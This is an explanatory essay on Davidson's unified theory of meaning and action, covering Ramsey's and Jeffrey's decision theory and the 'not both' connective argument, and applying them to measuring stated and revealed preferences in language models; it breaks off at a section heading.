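# Stated and revealed preferences in language models, and Davidson's unified theory of meaning and action

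## Belief, desire and meaning as three unknowns behind a choice

Donald Davidson's unified theory of meaning and action describes how an interpreter could work out together what a person believes, what they want, and what their words mean. Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher whose early work was in decision theory, thought the interpreter could start by knowing only which sentences the person would rather have true. Researchers now collect almost the same kind of evidence from language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to choose between two described outcomes, fit numbers to many of its answers, and compare those numbers with what the model says it values and with what it does.

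A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers then get an assistant by laying out a conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model fill in the Assistant's next turn. In post-training, developers adjust the model to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. The model produces each reply by sampling, which means drawing each piece of text at random according to the probabilities. The same question can therefore get "A" seven times in ten and "B" the other three, so careful experimenters ask it many times.

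Pretraining and post-training both shape what a model says about itself. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, and they trace such slips to the human characters in the pretraining text. Post-training can shape self-descriptions more directly. If a developer rewards modest answers to questions about what the model wants, the model will tend to give modest answers, whatever pattern its other choices follow.

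### What one choice leaves open

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of these outcomes it would prefer:

- A. A malaria charity receives $100 if it rains in Sydney tomorrow, and otherwise nothing.
- B. The charity receives $40 whatever the weather.

We usually explain a choice, such as a model picking A, by pairing a desire with a belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. When the result is uncertain, both the desire and the belief come in degrees. In his 1980 essay on the unified theory, Davidson treated a choice as the product of how much the agent values the possible consequences and how strongly the agent expects them.

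Suppose the charity's getting nothing has value 0, its getting $100 has value 1, and its getting $40 has value *x*. If the model's degree of belief in rain is *p*, the bet is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*. So the model picks A when *p* is greater than *x*. An experimenter who sees it pick A learns only that *p* is greater than *x*, and even this assumes that the model weighs outcomes by their likelihood and does not care about rain for its own sake.

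Very different models satisfy this condition. One thinks rain fairly likely (*p* = 0.6) and puts $40 halfway up the scale (*x* = 0.5). Another thinks rain unlikely (*p* = 0.2) but sees little value in $40 (*x* = 0.1), perhaps because it thinks the charity needs the whole $100 to buy anything worthwhile. A third model values the money as the first does and agrees with the second that Sydney, Australia, will probably stay dry. It also picks A, because it takes "Sydney" to mean the town in Nova Scotia, where it expects rain. If it had understood the sentence as the experimenter did, it would have chosen B.

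The experimenter can learn more by offering a choice between $100 if it rains in Sydney and $100 if it does not. Because the prize is the same either way, the choice doesn't depend on how much the model values money, only on whether it thinks rain is more likely than not. The first model bets on rain and the second bets against it, but the Nova Scotia model also bets on rain, so the experimenter still can't distinguish it from the first. The experimenter might then offer bets on rain "in the city with the famous opera house", but how the model understands these new words is as uncertain as how it understands "Sydney".

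There is reason for optimism because the same unknowns recur across choices. Ten possible events and ten sums of money make a hundred bets, but an interpreter who already knows what the sentences mean has only ten degrees of belief and ten values to find. Words recur too, so an odd reading of "Sydney" should conflict with some of the choices in a long enough list. This depends on the model having fairly stable beliefs, values and meanings. If they shift with each rewording of the question, extra answers add noise without helping to identify them.

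### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Davidson came to the problem from language. His teacher W. V. O. Quine had imagined a translator who meets an unknown language and has only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings as evidence. In Davidson's version, radical interpretation, the interpreter also has no prior knowledge of what the speaker believes. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, gives an example of the sparse data such an interpreter has: a certain system produced the words "es regnet" at a time when rain was falling.

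If the speaker believes that it is raining, the words probably mean that it is raining. But perhaps the speaker has mistaken the rain for snow, and the words mean that it is snowing. The interpreter needs to know either the belief or the meaning to work out the other. Desires raise the same difficulty. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of his essays, Davidson (2004) argued that beliefs, values and the meanings of utterances depend on one another so closely that an interpreter must work out all three together. He also came to think that desire was the most basic of these attitudes for interpretation. This is partly why the unified theory starts from preferences, whereas his earlier work started from the sentences a speaker holds true.

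Davidson's way into the circle was the principle of charity, which combines consistency and correctness. Consistency requires the interpreter to find a speaker whose beliefs mostly fit with each other and with the speaker's conduct. Correctness requires the interpreter, in the simplest cases, to take a speaker's beliefs to be about whatever in the surroundings causes them, and so to be largely true. Charity lets the interpreter guess that "es regnet" means that it is raining, test the guess on other utterances, and keep revising beliefs and meanings until they fit together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any particular attribution can turn out to be wrong. The speaker may really have mistaken rain for snow. But the interpreter cannot give up the presumption that the speaker generally has good sense, since without it no utterance is evidence for anything.

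The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that no field linguist works this way and no child learns a first language this way. Davidson agreed, but replied that he was asking what makes thought and speech intelligible to others, not describing what linguists or children do. People who experiment on language models are not radical interpreters either. They write their questions in English and assume that the model's words mean what English words mean. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it fixes meaning, one of the three unknowns, without testing it. If the model misreads a question, the misreading will then look like a strange belief or desire.

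The correctness half of charity is also harder to apply to a model than to a person. Davidson discussed Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. He did not rule out thinking machines, but he objected that the test does not let the questioner observe "enough of what is outside" the machine. To learn what the machine's words are about, he argued, an interpreter has to see which things in a shared world prompt them. A forced choice typed into a chat window has much the same limitation.

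### Interpretationism

Charity is a rule for finding out what someone thinks. Interpretationism is the stronger view that having beliefs and desires consists partly in being successfully interpreted by this method. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a formulation from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) applies the view to chatbots. On that formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when an observer can predict its behavior "sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. Byrne finds the underlying idea in both Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that being a believer is just being reliably predictable as one.

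The definition needs the word "rational" because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can make sense of any behaviour. A model that picks at random could be said to want something different every second. An attribution has content only if there is a standard for how beliefs, desires and actions ought to fit together. The evidence for an attribution is that it also holds in situations other than those where the interpreter formed it. "Sufficiently well" has to leave the threshold open, because people aren't perfectly consistent either.

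A common objection is that the definition would count a thermometer as having beliefs and desires, since its behaviour is very predictable. Dennett answered that a system has them only when attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this "supplemented" interpretationism, as opposed to the "pure" kind, which lacks this condition. It notes that neither kind requires any particular internal structure, which is why language models are candidates for having beliefs and desires.

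By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that model outputs lack literal meaning because it requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, one of the three unknowns, meaning, is not there to be found. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a way around this problem: even new text written by a model may inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. That would give "A" a meaning, but it would not show that the model wants anything.

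In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers assumes less by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he defines these exactly as interpretationists define belief and desire, but doesn't claim that they are real beliefs and desires. The choice between the two vocabularies makes no difference to the experiments, because the tests of prediction are the same in both.

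It is harder to say whose beliefs and desires these are. Davidson could assume that one body meant one speaker. With a language model, as Smolin and Wilder note, the believer might be the underlying model, a character it plays, or a single conversation. This matters because two contradictory answers count against a speaker's rationality only if the same speaker gave both.

### Stated and revealed preferences

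Economists came to the gap between what people say and what they do differently. In papers published in 1938 and 1948, Paul Samuelson tried to derive the laws of consumer demand from purchases alone because, according to the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference*, an observer can see what people buy but not what they prefer. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the first. If prices change and she buys the second when she could still afford the first, no fixed ranking fits both purchases.

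Samuelson's approach infers what people desire from what they choose, treating belief and meaning as known. This works in shops because the economist can usually take both for granted. The inference fails when, for example, someone buys decaffeinated coffee after misreading the label, because the purchase doesn't reveal a taste for it.

People's stated preferences often differ from those their choices reveal. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) summarise the usual explanation: people tend to state ideals, intentions or what sounds respectable, while context and trade-offs put pressure on their choices. For example, a person can sincerely value exercise and still take the lift. Gu and colleagues expect a similar gap in language models, which learn from text full of human inconsistency.

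For language models, we need to distinguish three grades of evidence rather than two. A *stated preference* is what a model says it values or prefers when nothing follows from the answer, for instance that it would rather a charity had a small, certain income than a large, uncertain one. A *scenario choice* is what it picks in a described situation that it is not in. The Sydney bet is an example, as long as no charity stands to gain or lose by the answer. An *enacted choice* is one the model must then carry out, such as picking which of two tasks it will do.

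Researchers use the word "revealed" both for choices in hypothetical scenarios and for choices the model acts on. Gu and colleagues use it for scenario choices. In one prompt, they tell the model that it is Peter, who is good-looking and earns $80,000 a year, and have it choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) also use "revealed choices" for how models divide a sum of money in an allocation game. Other authors reserve the term for choices of tasks that the model then performs. These are different kinds of evidence, and a gap between what a model says it prefers and what it chooses in a scenario may be weak evidence of how it acts.

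Alongside Peter's choice, Gu and colleagues ask a general question about whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success in choosing a partner. This pairing shows how easily belief and desire can be confused. Answering yes expresses a belief about people and doesn't commit the model to any preference of its own, so a model can answer yes and then pick the richer woman without contradicting itself.

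Of the three grades, enacted choices are the strongest evidence about conduct, but they still leave open what the model believed when it chose. A model that reads "you will now do the task you pick" may not expect to do the task, and experimenters also write that sentence in prompts where it is false.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility is a number given to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Purchases of the kind Samuelson studied yield only *ordinal* utilities, in which the order of the numbers is meaningful but the distances between them are not. If a model prefers that the charity get $100 rather than $40, and $40 rather than nothing, then the utilities 2, 1 and 0 represent its preferences, and so do 100, 1 and 0. But if the model gives rain a 0.3 chance, the two sets lead to different choices on the Sydney bet. With the first set, $40 is halfway up the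 scale, and the model should refuse the bet. With the second, $40 is a hundredth of the way up, and the model should accept.

Bets therefore need *cardinal* utilities, in which the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as with temperature. If the morning warmed up twice as much as the afternoon in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. Likewise, multiplying every utility by ten and adding three leaves the utility of $40 halfway between those of nothing and $100.

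To place $40 on a model's utility scale, an experimenter can offer the model a choice between a certain $40 and a bet that pays $100 at a stated chance, then raise the chance until the model switches to the bet. If it switches at 30 per cent, $40 sits 0.3 of the way up the scale, provided that the model believes the stated chance. Another method samples the same choice repeatedly and treats an outcome that wins 95 times in 100 as further ahead of its alternative than one that wins 55 times. Most utility estimates for language models rest on some version of this method. With either method, each model's scale has its own zero and unit, so a utility of 5 for the same outcome in two models does not show that their preferences for it are equally strong.

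## How Davidson's unified theory gets from preferences among sentences to beliefs, desires and meanings

An experimenter who offers a model bets at stated chances has to trust that the model believes those chances. In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to recover beliefs and desires from choices without that trust, but he still assumed that subject and experimenter understood the words of the bets alike. Davidson tried to remove this assumption too, by recovering meanings along with beliefs and desires. He worked on this unified theory for more than twenty years, chiefly in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), *The Structure and Content of Truth* (1990) and *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* (1995).

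### Ramsey's method

Ramsey needed an event that the subject thinks exactly as likely to happen as not, and he needed to find it from choices alone. Suppose the subject would rather have a bottle of wine than a bar of chocolate, and doesn't care for its own sake how a coin lands. The experimenter offers two bets:

- wine if the coin lands heads, chocolate if it lands tails;
- chocolate if it lands heads, wine if it lands tails.

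As with the pair of bets on rain in Sydney, the choice shows which outcome the subject thinks more likely. If the subject doesn't care which prize goes with which outcome, they must think heads and tails equally likely. Otherwise the experimenter tries another event.

The experimenter can now use the coin to measure desire, assigning 0 to the chocolate and 1 to the wine. Either bet is worth 0.5, so if the subject is indifferent between the bet and a cinema ticket, the ticket is worth 0.5 too. A coin toss between the ticket and the wine is worth 0.75, and the experimenter can keep halving the intervals as long as there are prizes with the values in between. Once the prizes have values, the experimenter can use them to measure beliefs. Suppose a bet pays wine if it rains and chocolate if it doesn't. If the subject is indifferent between that bet and a prize worth 0.75, the subject's degree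 of belief in rain is 0.75.

This method works only if a person's choices are consistent. If someone prefers wine to chocolate, chocolate to the ticket and the ticket to wine, the experimenter cannot place the ticket in a ranking with the other two. Ramsey therefore set conditions on the pattern of preferences and showed that degrees of belief and utilities can describe anyone who meets them. Decision theorists call a proof of this kind a representation theorem. The conditions allow people to want anything, as long as their wants and beliefs fit together. Someone who violates them can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In his 1980 essay, Davidson treated the conditions as part of what it is to act for reasons at all, rather than as a psychological hypothesis that Ramsey happened to need.

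### The trouble with describing a bet

Davidson had tried this kind of measurement on people at Stanford in the 1950s. He, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel offered subjects a series of gambles and used their choices to build a utility scale. Harnay and Rème, in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), describe how the subjects' beliefs kept changing. The die was marked with nonsense syllables, but subjects grew attached to any syllable that came up three times running. They also became optimistic about the next bet after a run of wins and pessimistic after a run of losses. The team responded by postponing the payoffs and rotating three dice. In 1976 Davidson wrote that decision theory became "eminently testable, and palpably false" once he and his colleagues had defined preference by behaviour.

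Davidson's main complaint was about language, and he published it only about twenty years after the experiments. In 1954, the psychologist Ward Edwards had tested whether people choose differently when the description of a bet puts the loss before the gain. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, as Harnay and Rème quote it, Davidson turned Edwards's "presentation problem" into a question about meaning. To learn how someone ranks complicated gambles, an experimenter has to describe them in words, and Davidson asked how the experimenter can know what those words mean to the subject.

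Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, illustrates the problem with a later and more famous result from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

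Psychologists usually take this *framing effect* to show that people's preferences shift with the description. But some subjects may have understood "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". For them, the two descriptions would have meant different programmes, so their choices would be consistent. It is hard to say how much of the effect this explains, and an experimenter who assumes that subjects understand the wording as intended cannot investigate it.

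Even if wording made no difference, gambles would be a poor starting point for an interpreter who doesn't yet know the speaker's language. A gamble ties an outcome to an event, as in "you win a horse if the coin comes up heads". To tell that a speaker has understood a sentence as a gamble, the interpreter must already have worked out much of the speaker's language, including something like "if". The interpreter must also know that the speaker doesn't care about heads as such, and that the prospect of winning the horse hasn't affected how likely the speaker thinks heads is. In a laboratory, one can choose events for which this is roughly true, but Davidson wanted a method that would work for any sentence, so he gave up gambles.

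### Preferring one sentence true

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already worked out a decision theory without gambles, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Ramsey's subjects prefer prizes, have beliefs about events and choose between bets, whereas Jeffrey's agents have all these attitudes towards propositions, which are what sentences express. An agent can believe to some degree that the next card is a club, and can also want it to be one. The theory needs nothing extra to represent risk, because making one proposition true usually leaves others open. For example, making "I bet a dollar" true doesn't settle whether "the next card is a club" is true.

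A radical interpreter cannot start from preferences among propositions, however, because knowing which proposition someone prefers already involves knowing what they mean. Davidson kept Jeffrey's theory but replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter cannot yet understand. At this stage, each piece of evidence is that the speaker would rather one sentence were true than another. Davidson called this relation *preferring true*, and it is the only psychological notion the interpreter starts with.

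Davidson's point in the 1990 essay was that an interpreter can record a speaker's preferences among sentences without understanding the sentences. For example, a speaker could be given cards printed with sentences in a script the interpreter can't read, and sort them by how much they want each sentence to be true. The interpreter could still record the order. Preferring a sentence true is an attitude, so Davidson was not trying to reduce the mind to behaviour. But it is an attitude to sentences, which an observer can identify by their shape or sound.

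The interpreter needs some way to know that the cards are in order of preference, rather than of likelihood or length. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, notes that Davidson doesn't discuss how one would test for the attitude. But in *What Thought Requires*, another essay in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson argued that if the test were wrong, the theory would yield nothing intelligible, and the interpreter would know to try a different test. This is plausible if the cards are ordered by length, but less obviously right if they are ordered by an attitude that resembles preference, such as the speaker's sense of which sentences it would be proper to want true.

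Davidson's earlier work started from the attitude of holding a sentence true, but he came to think, for two reasons, that this was not enough. Holding true has no degrees, and an interpreter needs degrees to see how strongly a speaker takes one sentence to support another. It also has no direct connection with action. An interpreter can't tell from a person's actions that they accept a sentence without already assuming a lot about what the person is trying to achieve.

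### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey measured how much an agent wants a proposition by its *desirability*, which is easiest to think of as how welcome the news of its truth would be. His central principle concerns two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, at least one of which has some chance of being true. Writing P for degree of belief and des for desirability:

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

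This is an average weighted by probability. Suppose a raffle ticket might win a holiday, with desirability 10 and probability 0.01, or a mug, with desirability 1 and probability 0.09. The news that the ticket has won one or the other has desirability (0.1 + 0.09) / 0.1, or 1.9. That is much closer to the mug's desirability than to the holiday's, because the prize is probably the mug.

The formula serves the same purpose as Ramsey's gambles but needs fewer assumptions. In Davidson's example, an agent considers betting a dollar that the next card is a club, and expects five dollars if it is. The desirability of betting is the average of the desirabilities of betting-and-a-club and betting-and-no-club, each weighted by its likelihood. The formula still applies if the agent likes clubs, or thinks there is some chance of being paid even when the card is a heart, because both facts are reflected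 in the desirabilities being averaged.

The formula also connects belief with desire. Take any sentence S and its negation, not-S. "S or not-S" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, so learning it is no news at all, and Jeffrey gave it desirability 0. Since P(S) and P(not-S) add up to 1, the formula becomes:

0 = P(S) × des(S) + [1 − P(S)] × des(not-S)

Suppose that S is "I will get the job", with des(S) = 3 and des(not-S) = −1. Then 3P(S) − [1 − P(S)] = 0, so 4P(S) = 1 and P(S) = 0.25. Getting the job would be three times as good as not getting it would be bad, so the two balance only if the agent thinks failure is three times as likely as success. If des(S) stays at 3, the worse failure would be for the agent, the more likely the agent must think success is. With des(not-S) = −9, for example, P(S) is 0.75.

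It follows that a sentence S and its negation cannot both rank above a tautology or both rank below it. If both ranked above it, the average of two positive numbers would have to be 0. A person with such preferences would find it good news that S is true and good news that S is false, though they already knew it had to be one or the other.

An interpreter can check this rule from the order of the cards, without any numbers. But the interpreter has to know which card is the negation of which, and which cards are tautologies. So the interpreter must next find the speaker's words for "not", "and" and "or".

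### Finding "not both" in an unknown language

These words are *truth-functional connectives*, which means that the truth of a sentence built with one of them depends only on whether its parts are true. Davidson looked for a single connective from which he could define all the others. It took him three attempts, which Rabinowicz reconstructs.

In the 1980 essay as first published, Davidson tried to identify the connective "neither … nor". His test relied on the principle that someone who prefers p to q must prefer not-q to not-p. This is false, because winning the lottery would be better news than receiving one's salary on time, but not receiving one's salary would be worse news than not winning the lottery. Davidson recognised that the principle had exceptions and hoped to restrict the test to sentences that are probabilistically independent of each other. The restriction would not have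 helped, since winning the lottery and receiving one's salary are almost completely independent.

In a lecture in Oslo in 1979, Davidson tried "either … or, but not both", assuming that such a sentence must rank between its two parts. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that it need not. If three equally likely prizes are worth 0, 2 and 3, then "you get the first or the second" is worth 1, and "you get the first or the third" is worth 1.5. If exactly one of those sentences is true, you get the second or the third prize, so the combined sentence is worth 2.5, more than either part.

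Davidson presented the argument he kept in lectures at Uppsala in 1980, with Kanger as his host, and it appears in the version of the 1980 essay printed in *Problems of Rationality*. It uses "not both", which logicians call the *Sheffer stroke*. Suppose the speaker has a word "blick" that joins sentences in pairs, and the interpreter suspects that "p blick q" means "not both p and q". On this hypothesis:

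- "p blick p" means "not both p and p", which is just "not p";
- "q blick (q blick q)" means "not both q and not-q", which is a tautology.

The rule about tautologies then becomes a rule about the order of sentences in which the interpreter recognises only "blick". For every p and q, if p ranks above "q blick (q blick q)", then "p blick p" must not also rank above it. If p ranks below it, "p blick p" must not also rank below it. Davidson added that for some p and q, "p blick p" and "q blick q" must rank differently. (In his own formula a compound, "t blick u", stands where q does here. Rabinowicz points out that the shorter version is enough.)

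The test works by elimination, and it helps to see how the main rivals fail.

| If "blick" meant | "p blick p" would mean | "q blick (q blick q)" would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", or "or" | p | q | Fails: whenever p ranks above q, the rule says that p must not rank above q |
| "if … then" | a tautology | a tautology | Fails: all sentences of the form "p blick p" would rank the same |
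| "neither … nor" | not p | a contradiction | Passes both of Davidson's conditions |
| "not both" | not p | a tautology | Passes |

Davidson claimed that only "not both" could pass the test. Rabinowicz found that "neither … nor" also passes, because contradictions have no place in the ranking. Their probability is 0, so Jeffrey's formula gives them no desirability, and a rule about what ranks above or below a contradiction never applies. To rule out "neither … nor", the interpreter must also check that the speaker ranks "q blick (q blick q)" against other sentences.

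Once the interpreter knows that "blick" means "not both", they can work out the other connectives. If the speaker always ranks "na p" equally with "p blick p", then "na" means "not". "P and q" is the negation of "p blick q", and "p or q" is "not-p blick not-q".

Two gaps remain. The elimination covers only truth-functional connectives, and the speaker may have others that behave the same way in the ranking, such as Rabinowicz's examples "it is impossible that both" and "it is improbable that both". The argument also assumes that the speaker's preferences obey Jeffrey's conditions, which the interpreter can't check before identifying the connectives in which Jeffrey stated them. Rabinowicz answers both objections on Davidson's behalf by suggesting that the interpreter can adopt "not both" as a hypothesis, carry on, and revise it if the resulting preferences make no sense. That seems right,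 but it changes the argument. Davidson presented the connectives as something the interpreter could establish first and then build on. With Rabinowicz's repair, the interpreter has no secure first step and must judge the whole interpretation by how well it turns out.

The interpreter could have avoided much of this by also recording which sentences the speaker holds true and which false. The interpreter could then identify "blick" as "not both" directly, because the speaker holds "p blick q" false exactly when holding p and q both true. Davidson never explained why he refused this extra evidence. Rabinowicz guesses that he liked the elegance of using one kind of data, or that Jeffrey had made him suspicious of all-or-nothing belief.

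### From an order to numbers

The job example began with desirabilities of 3 and −1, but an interpreter knows only how the speaker ranks sentences. Jeffrey's test for equal probability uses only this ranking. For two sentences that the speaker ranks equally and above a tautology, the interpreter compares the negations. If the negations also rank equally, the speaker thinks the two sentences are equally likely. If one negation ranks higher, the speaker thinks the sentence it negates is less likely than the other.

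Suppose a speaker would be equally glad to learn that the red box contains money and to learn that the blue box does, but would be more disappointed to learn that the blue box is the one without money. Then the speaker thought money was more likely to be in the blue box than in the red one. If both pieces of good news have desirability 3, and their negations have desirability −1 for red and −3 for blue, the earlier formula gives probabilities of 0.25 for red and 0.5 for blue.

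Equally likely sentences replace Ramsey's coin. When two incompatible sentences have the same probability, Jeffrey's formula reduces to a plain average, so the desirability of "A or B" is exactly halfway between that of A and that of B. The interpreter can use such midpoints to build a scale of desirability, and can compare probabilities by counting how many equally likely sentences each possibility contains. Davidson relied on Jeffrey's proof for the details, and that proof requires the ranking to contain enough sentences of the right kinds. It leaves the numbers somewhat less fixed than Ramsey's does, which Davidson accepted because he expected similar indeterminacy in interpretation.

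All of this depends on how the subject ranks negations. If an experiment ranks a hundred outcomes against one another without including the negation of any outcome, Jeffrey's test can't be applied. The experiment may still produce an excellent scale of desires, but any beliefs would have to be inferred from other evidence.

### From degrees of belief to meanings

At this point the interpreter knows how likely the speaker thinks each sentence is to be true and how much the speaker wants it to be true, but cannot yet translate any of them. Davidson acknowledged in the 1980 essay that this stage needs a broader kind of evidence, because the interpreter must now notice which events in the world change the speaker's preferences, and with them the speaker's degrees of belief.

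Davidson started with what Quine called observation sentences, whose truth the speaker can settle by looking. The guess about "es regnet" gains support if the speaker's degree of belief in the sentence rises when rain starts and drops when it stops. Davidson's own example is a speaker whose confidence in "the coffee is ready" rises and falls with the state of the coffee. Both interpretations rely on the correctness half of charity.

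Most sentences aren't tied so directly to the scene. For these the interpreter uses *conditional probability*, which is how likely the speaker thinks one sentence is, supposing another is true. Because the interpreter has already found the word for "and", they can calculate the probability of A given B by dividing P(A and B) by P(B). Suppose the interpreter thinks one sentence means "there is a patter on the roof" but doesn't understand another. The speaker gives the unknown sentence a probability of 0.3, the patter 0.2, and both together 0.18. The unknown sentence then has a probability of 0.9 given the patter. Since this is higher than 0.3, the speaker treats a patter as evidence for the sentence, as they would if it meant that it was raining. Davidson thought the interpreter could go on to interpret more and more theoretical words in this way, by seeing what the speaker treats as evidence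 for applying them.

An interpreter also needs to understand sentences that the speaker has never uttered. Davidson therefore drew on the work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how a finite set of rules can define truth for an artificial language. Some rules state what simple expressions apply to, and others state how the truth of a longer sentence depends on its parts. Together they yield a statement of when each sentence in the language is true, for example that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski assumed that he could already translate the sentences and used the translations to define truth. Davidson instead assumed that the interpreter already understands truth and used it to work out what the sentences mean. His interpreter starts with evidence about which sentences the speaker takes to be true, and when, and looks for the set of rules that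 fits it best. Davidson also made truth relative to a speaker and a time, because whether "I am cold" is true depends on who says it and when.

The interpreter finds these rules by looking for patterns of inference. A speaker who accepts sentences of the forms "a = b" and "a is F" will accept "b is F" whatever F means. This pattern helps the interpreter identify the sign for identity. The interpreter uses similar patterns to find the words for "all" and "some", and so to work out how sentences divide into names and predicates.

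We learn very little about a sentence's meaning from a single statement of its truth conditions. "Schnee ist weiß" is also true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. As Flaten explains, Davidson answered that no such statement gives a sentence's meaning on its own. The rules that produced it must also give the right truth conditions for every other sentence containing "Schnee" or "weiß", and a rule linking "Schnee" to grass would soon give the wrong ones.

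In the 1995 essay Davidson compared interpretation to measurement. We use numbers to keep track of weights, and an interpreter uses the interpreter's own sentences to keep track of another person's thoughts. The other person doesn't need to have those sentences in mind, just as a stick doesn't need to have numbers in it to be a metre long. He also noted a difference: people can agree on how numbers behave and check a measurement together, but interpreters can check their own standards of what makes sense only by using those standards again.

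### Flaten's simulation

Davidson described this procedure but never ran it, even on an invented speaker. Flaten found only two earlier attempts to model radical interpretation formally, by David Lewis in 1974 and Johannes Marti in 2016. Flaten made a third, using software for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which facts make others more or less likely.

Flaten imagined an interpreter who comes from a place where air pressure has nothing to do with rain. She watches a speaker from a region where the chance of rain is 60 per cent when the pressure is low and 30 per cent otherwise. Every morning the speaker checks a barometer, looks out of the window, and takes an umbrella if it is raining or the pressure is low. Flaten generated 1,000 such mornings in a spreadsheet. To represent charity, he gave the software the interpreter's beliefs as its starting assumptions about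 the speaker. Even so, the software's network included an arrow from air pressure to rain, which those assumptions had left out. When he removed an assumption about the order of events, the data left four possible networks, so he proposed ways to choose among them. One was to prefer the network the interpreter would find easiest to believe.

He then had the speaker comment on the weather, and added a coin toss as a distraction. The software ignored the coin and found the conditions under which the speaker made each remark. The speaker said "It probably will rain" when it was dry and the pressure was low, "It probably will not rain" when it was dry and the pressure was not low, and "It will rain" whenever it was already raining. Flaten counts these as truth conditions of the kind Davidson wanted.

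They are really conditions of utterance, though, and an interpreter who relied on his results would translate "It will rain" as "It is raining". Flaten replies that if it is raining now, it will still be raining in five minutes. This explains why the remark is true, but not how the interpreter could tell that it is about the future. The software also had an easy task, since the spreadsheet used fixed rules to produce the remarks and the speaker never lied, joked or kept quiet. Most importantly for the unified theory, the model contains no preferences. It starts from remarks that the speaker is assumed to believe, which was Davidson's method before he brought in desire. Flaten says that, of the things the model lacks, a preference order would make the most difference. The simulation supports the last stage of the construction, in a very simple world, but does not test the earlier stages.

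### What the construction is for

In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson called this route from preferences to meanings the "official story", but he did not think that anyone understands other people this way. Real interpreters, he said, never have enough of the evidence it requires and always have plenty of other kinds. They start by assuming a great deal about what people want and are likely to mean, and they need skill mainly when one of those assumptions fails. He meant the official story as an informal proof that the theory is adequate. If an interpreter *could* get from bare preferences to beliefs, desires and meanings by assuming a certain rational structure, that structure may be part of what makes thought and speech interpretable.

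This was the basis of his reply to Fodor and Chomsky. They complained that linguists and children do nothing of the sort, and he agreed. They also objected that radical interpretation ignores information any competent linguist would use, including Chomsky's evidence that much of grammar is innate. Davidson answered that he had never claimed his evidence was the only legitimate evidence. However much grammar children are born with, they still have to learn what the words of their own language mean from people who speak it. Even if everyone were born speaking English or Polish, he wrote, it would still be a question how we understand one another.

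Chomsky also objected to Davidson's remark that if a theory correctly describes what an interpreter can do, it adds nothing to say that some mechanism in the interpreter must correspond to the theory. Chomsky called this "utterly wrong-headed" from the standpoint of natural science. Davidson said he had meant only a truism: if a pill puts you to sleep, it adds nothing to say that something in the pill had the power to do so. He agreed it would be very interesting to know what the mechanism is.

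These exchanges reflected a disagreement about what a science of the mind requires. Fodor and Chomsky thought it needs mental states that depend only on what is inside the head, so that laws could connect them with brain states. Davidson's theory rules this out, because what the speaker's words mean depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the rain and the coffee. He conceded that psychology would then never reduce to physics, and said he didn't much care whether it still deserved to be called a science.

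The reply to Fodor and Chomsky is a good one, but it holds the project to a stricter standard. A description of how linguists work can be useful even if it is wrong in places, whereas gaps in the logic can defeat an argument that something is possible in principle. Those gaps therefore matter more here than any fact about children or fieldwork. Rabinowicz, who assessed the project on exactly these terms, judged its theoretical viability "strongly questionable".

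## How far preferences alone can fix what someone believes and means

Suppose an interpreter fills the gaps in Davidson's argument about "not both". They know the speaker's words for "not", "and" and "or", and they have a complete ranking of the speaker's sentences that obeys all of Jeffrey's conditions. They still can't calculate from the ranking alone exactly how strongly the speaker believes each sentence or wants it to be true, because more than one set of numbers fits the ranking.

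### Two readings of the same ranking

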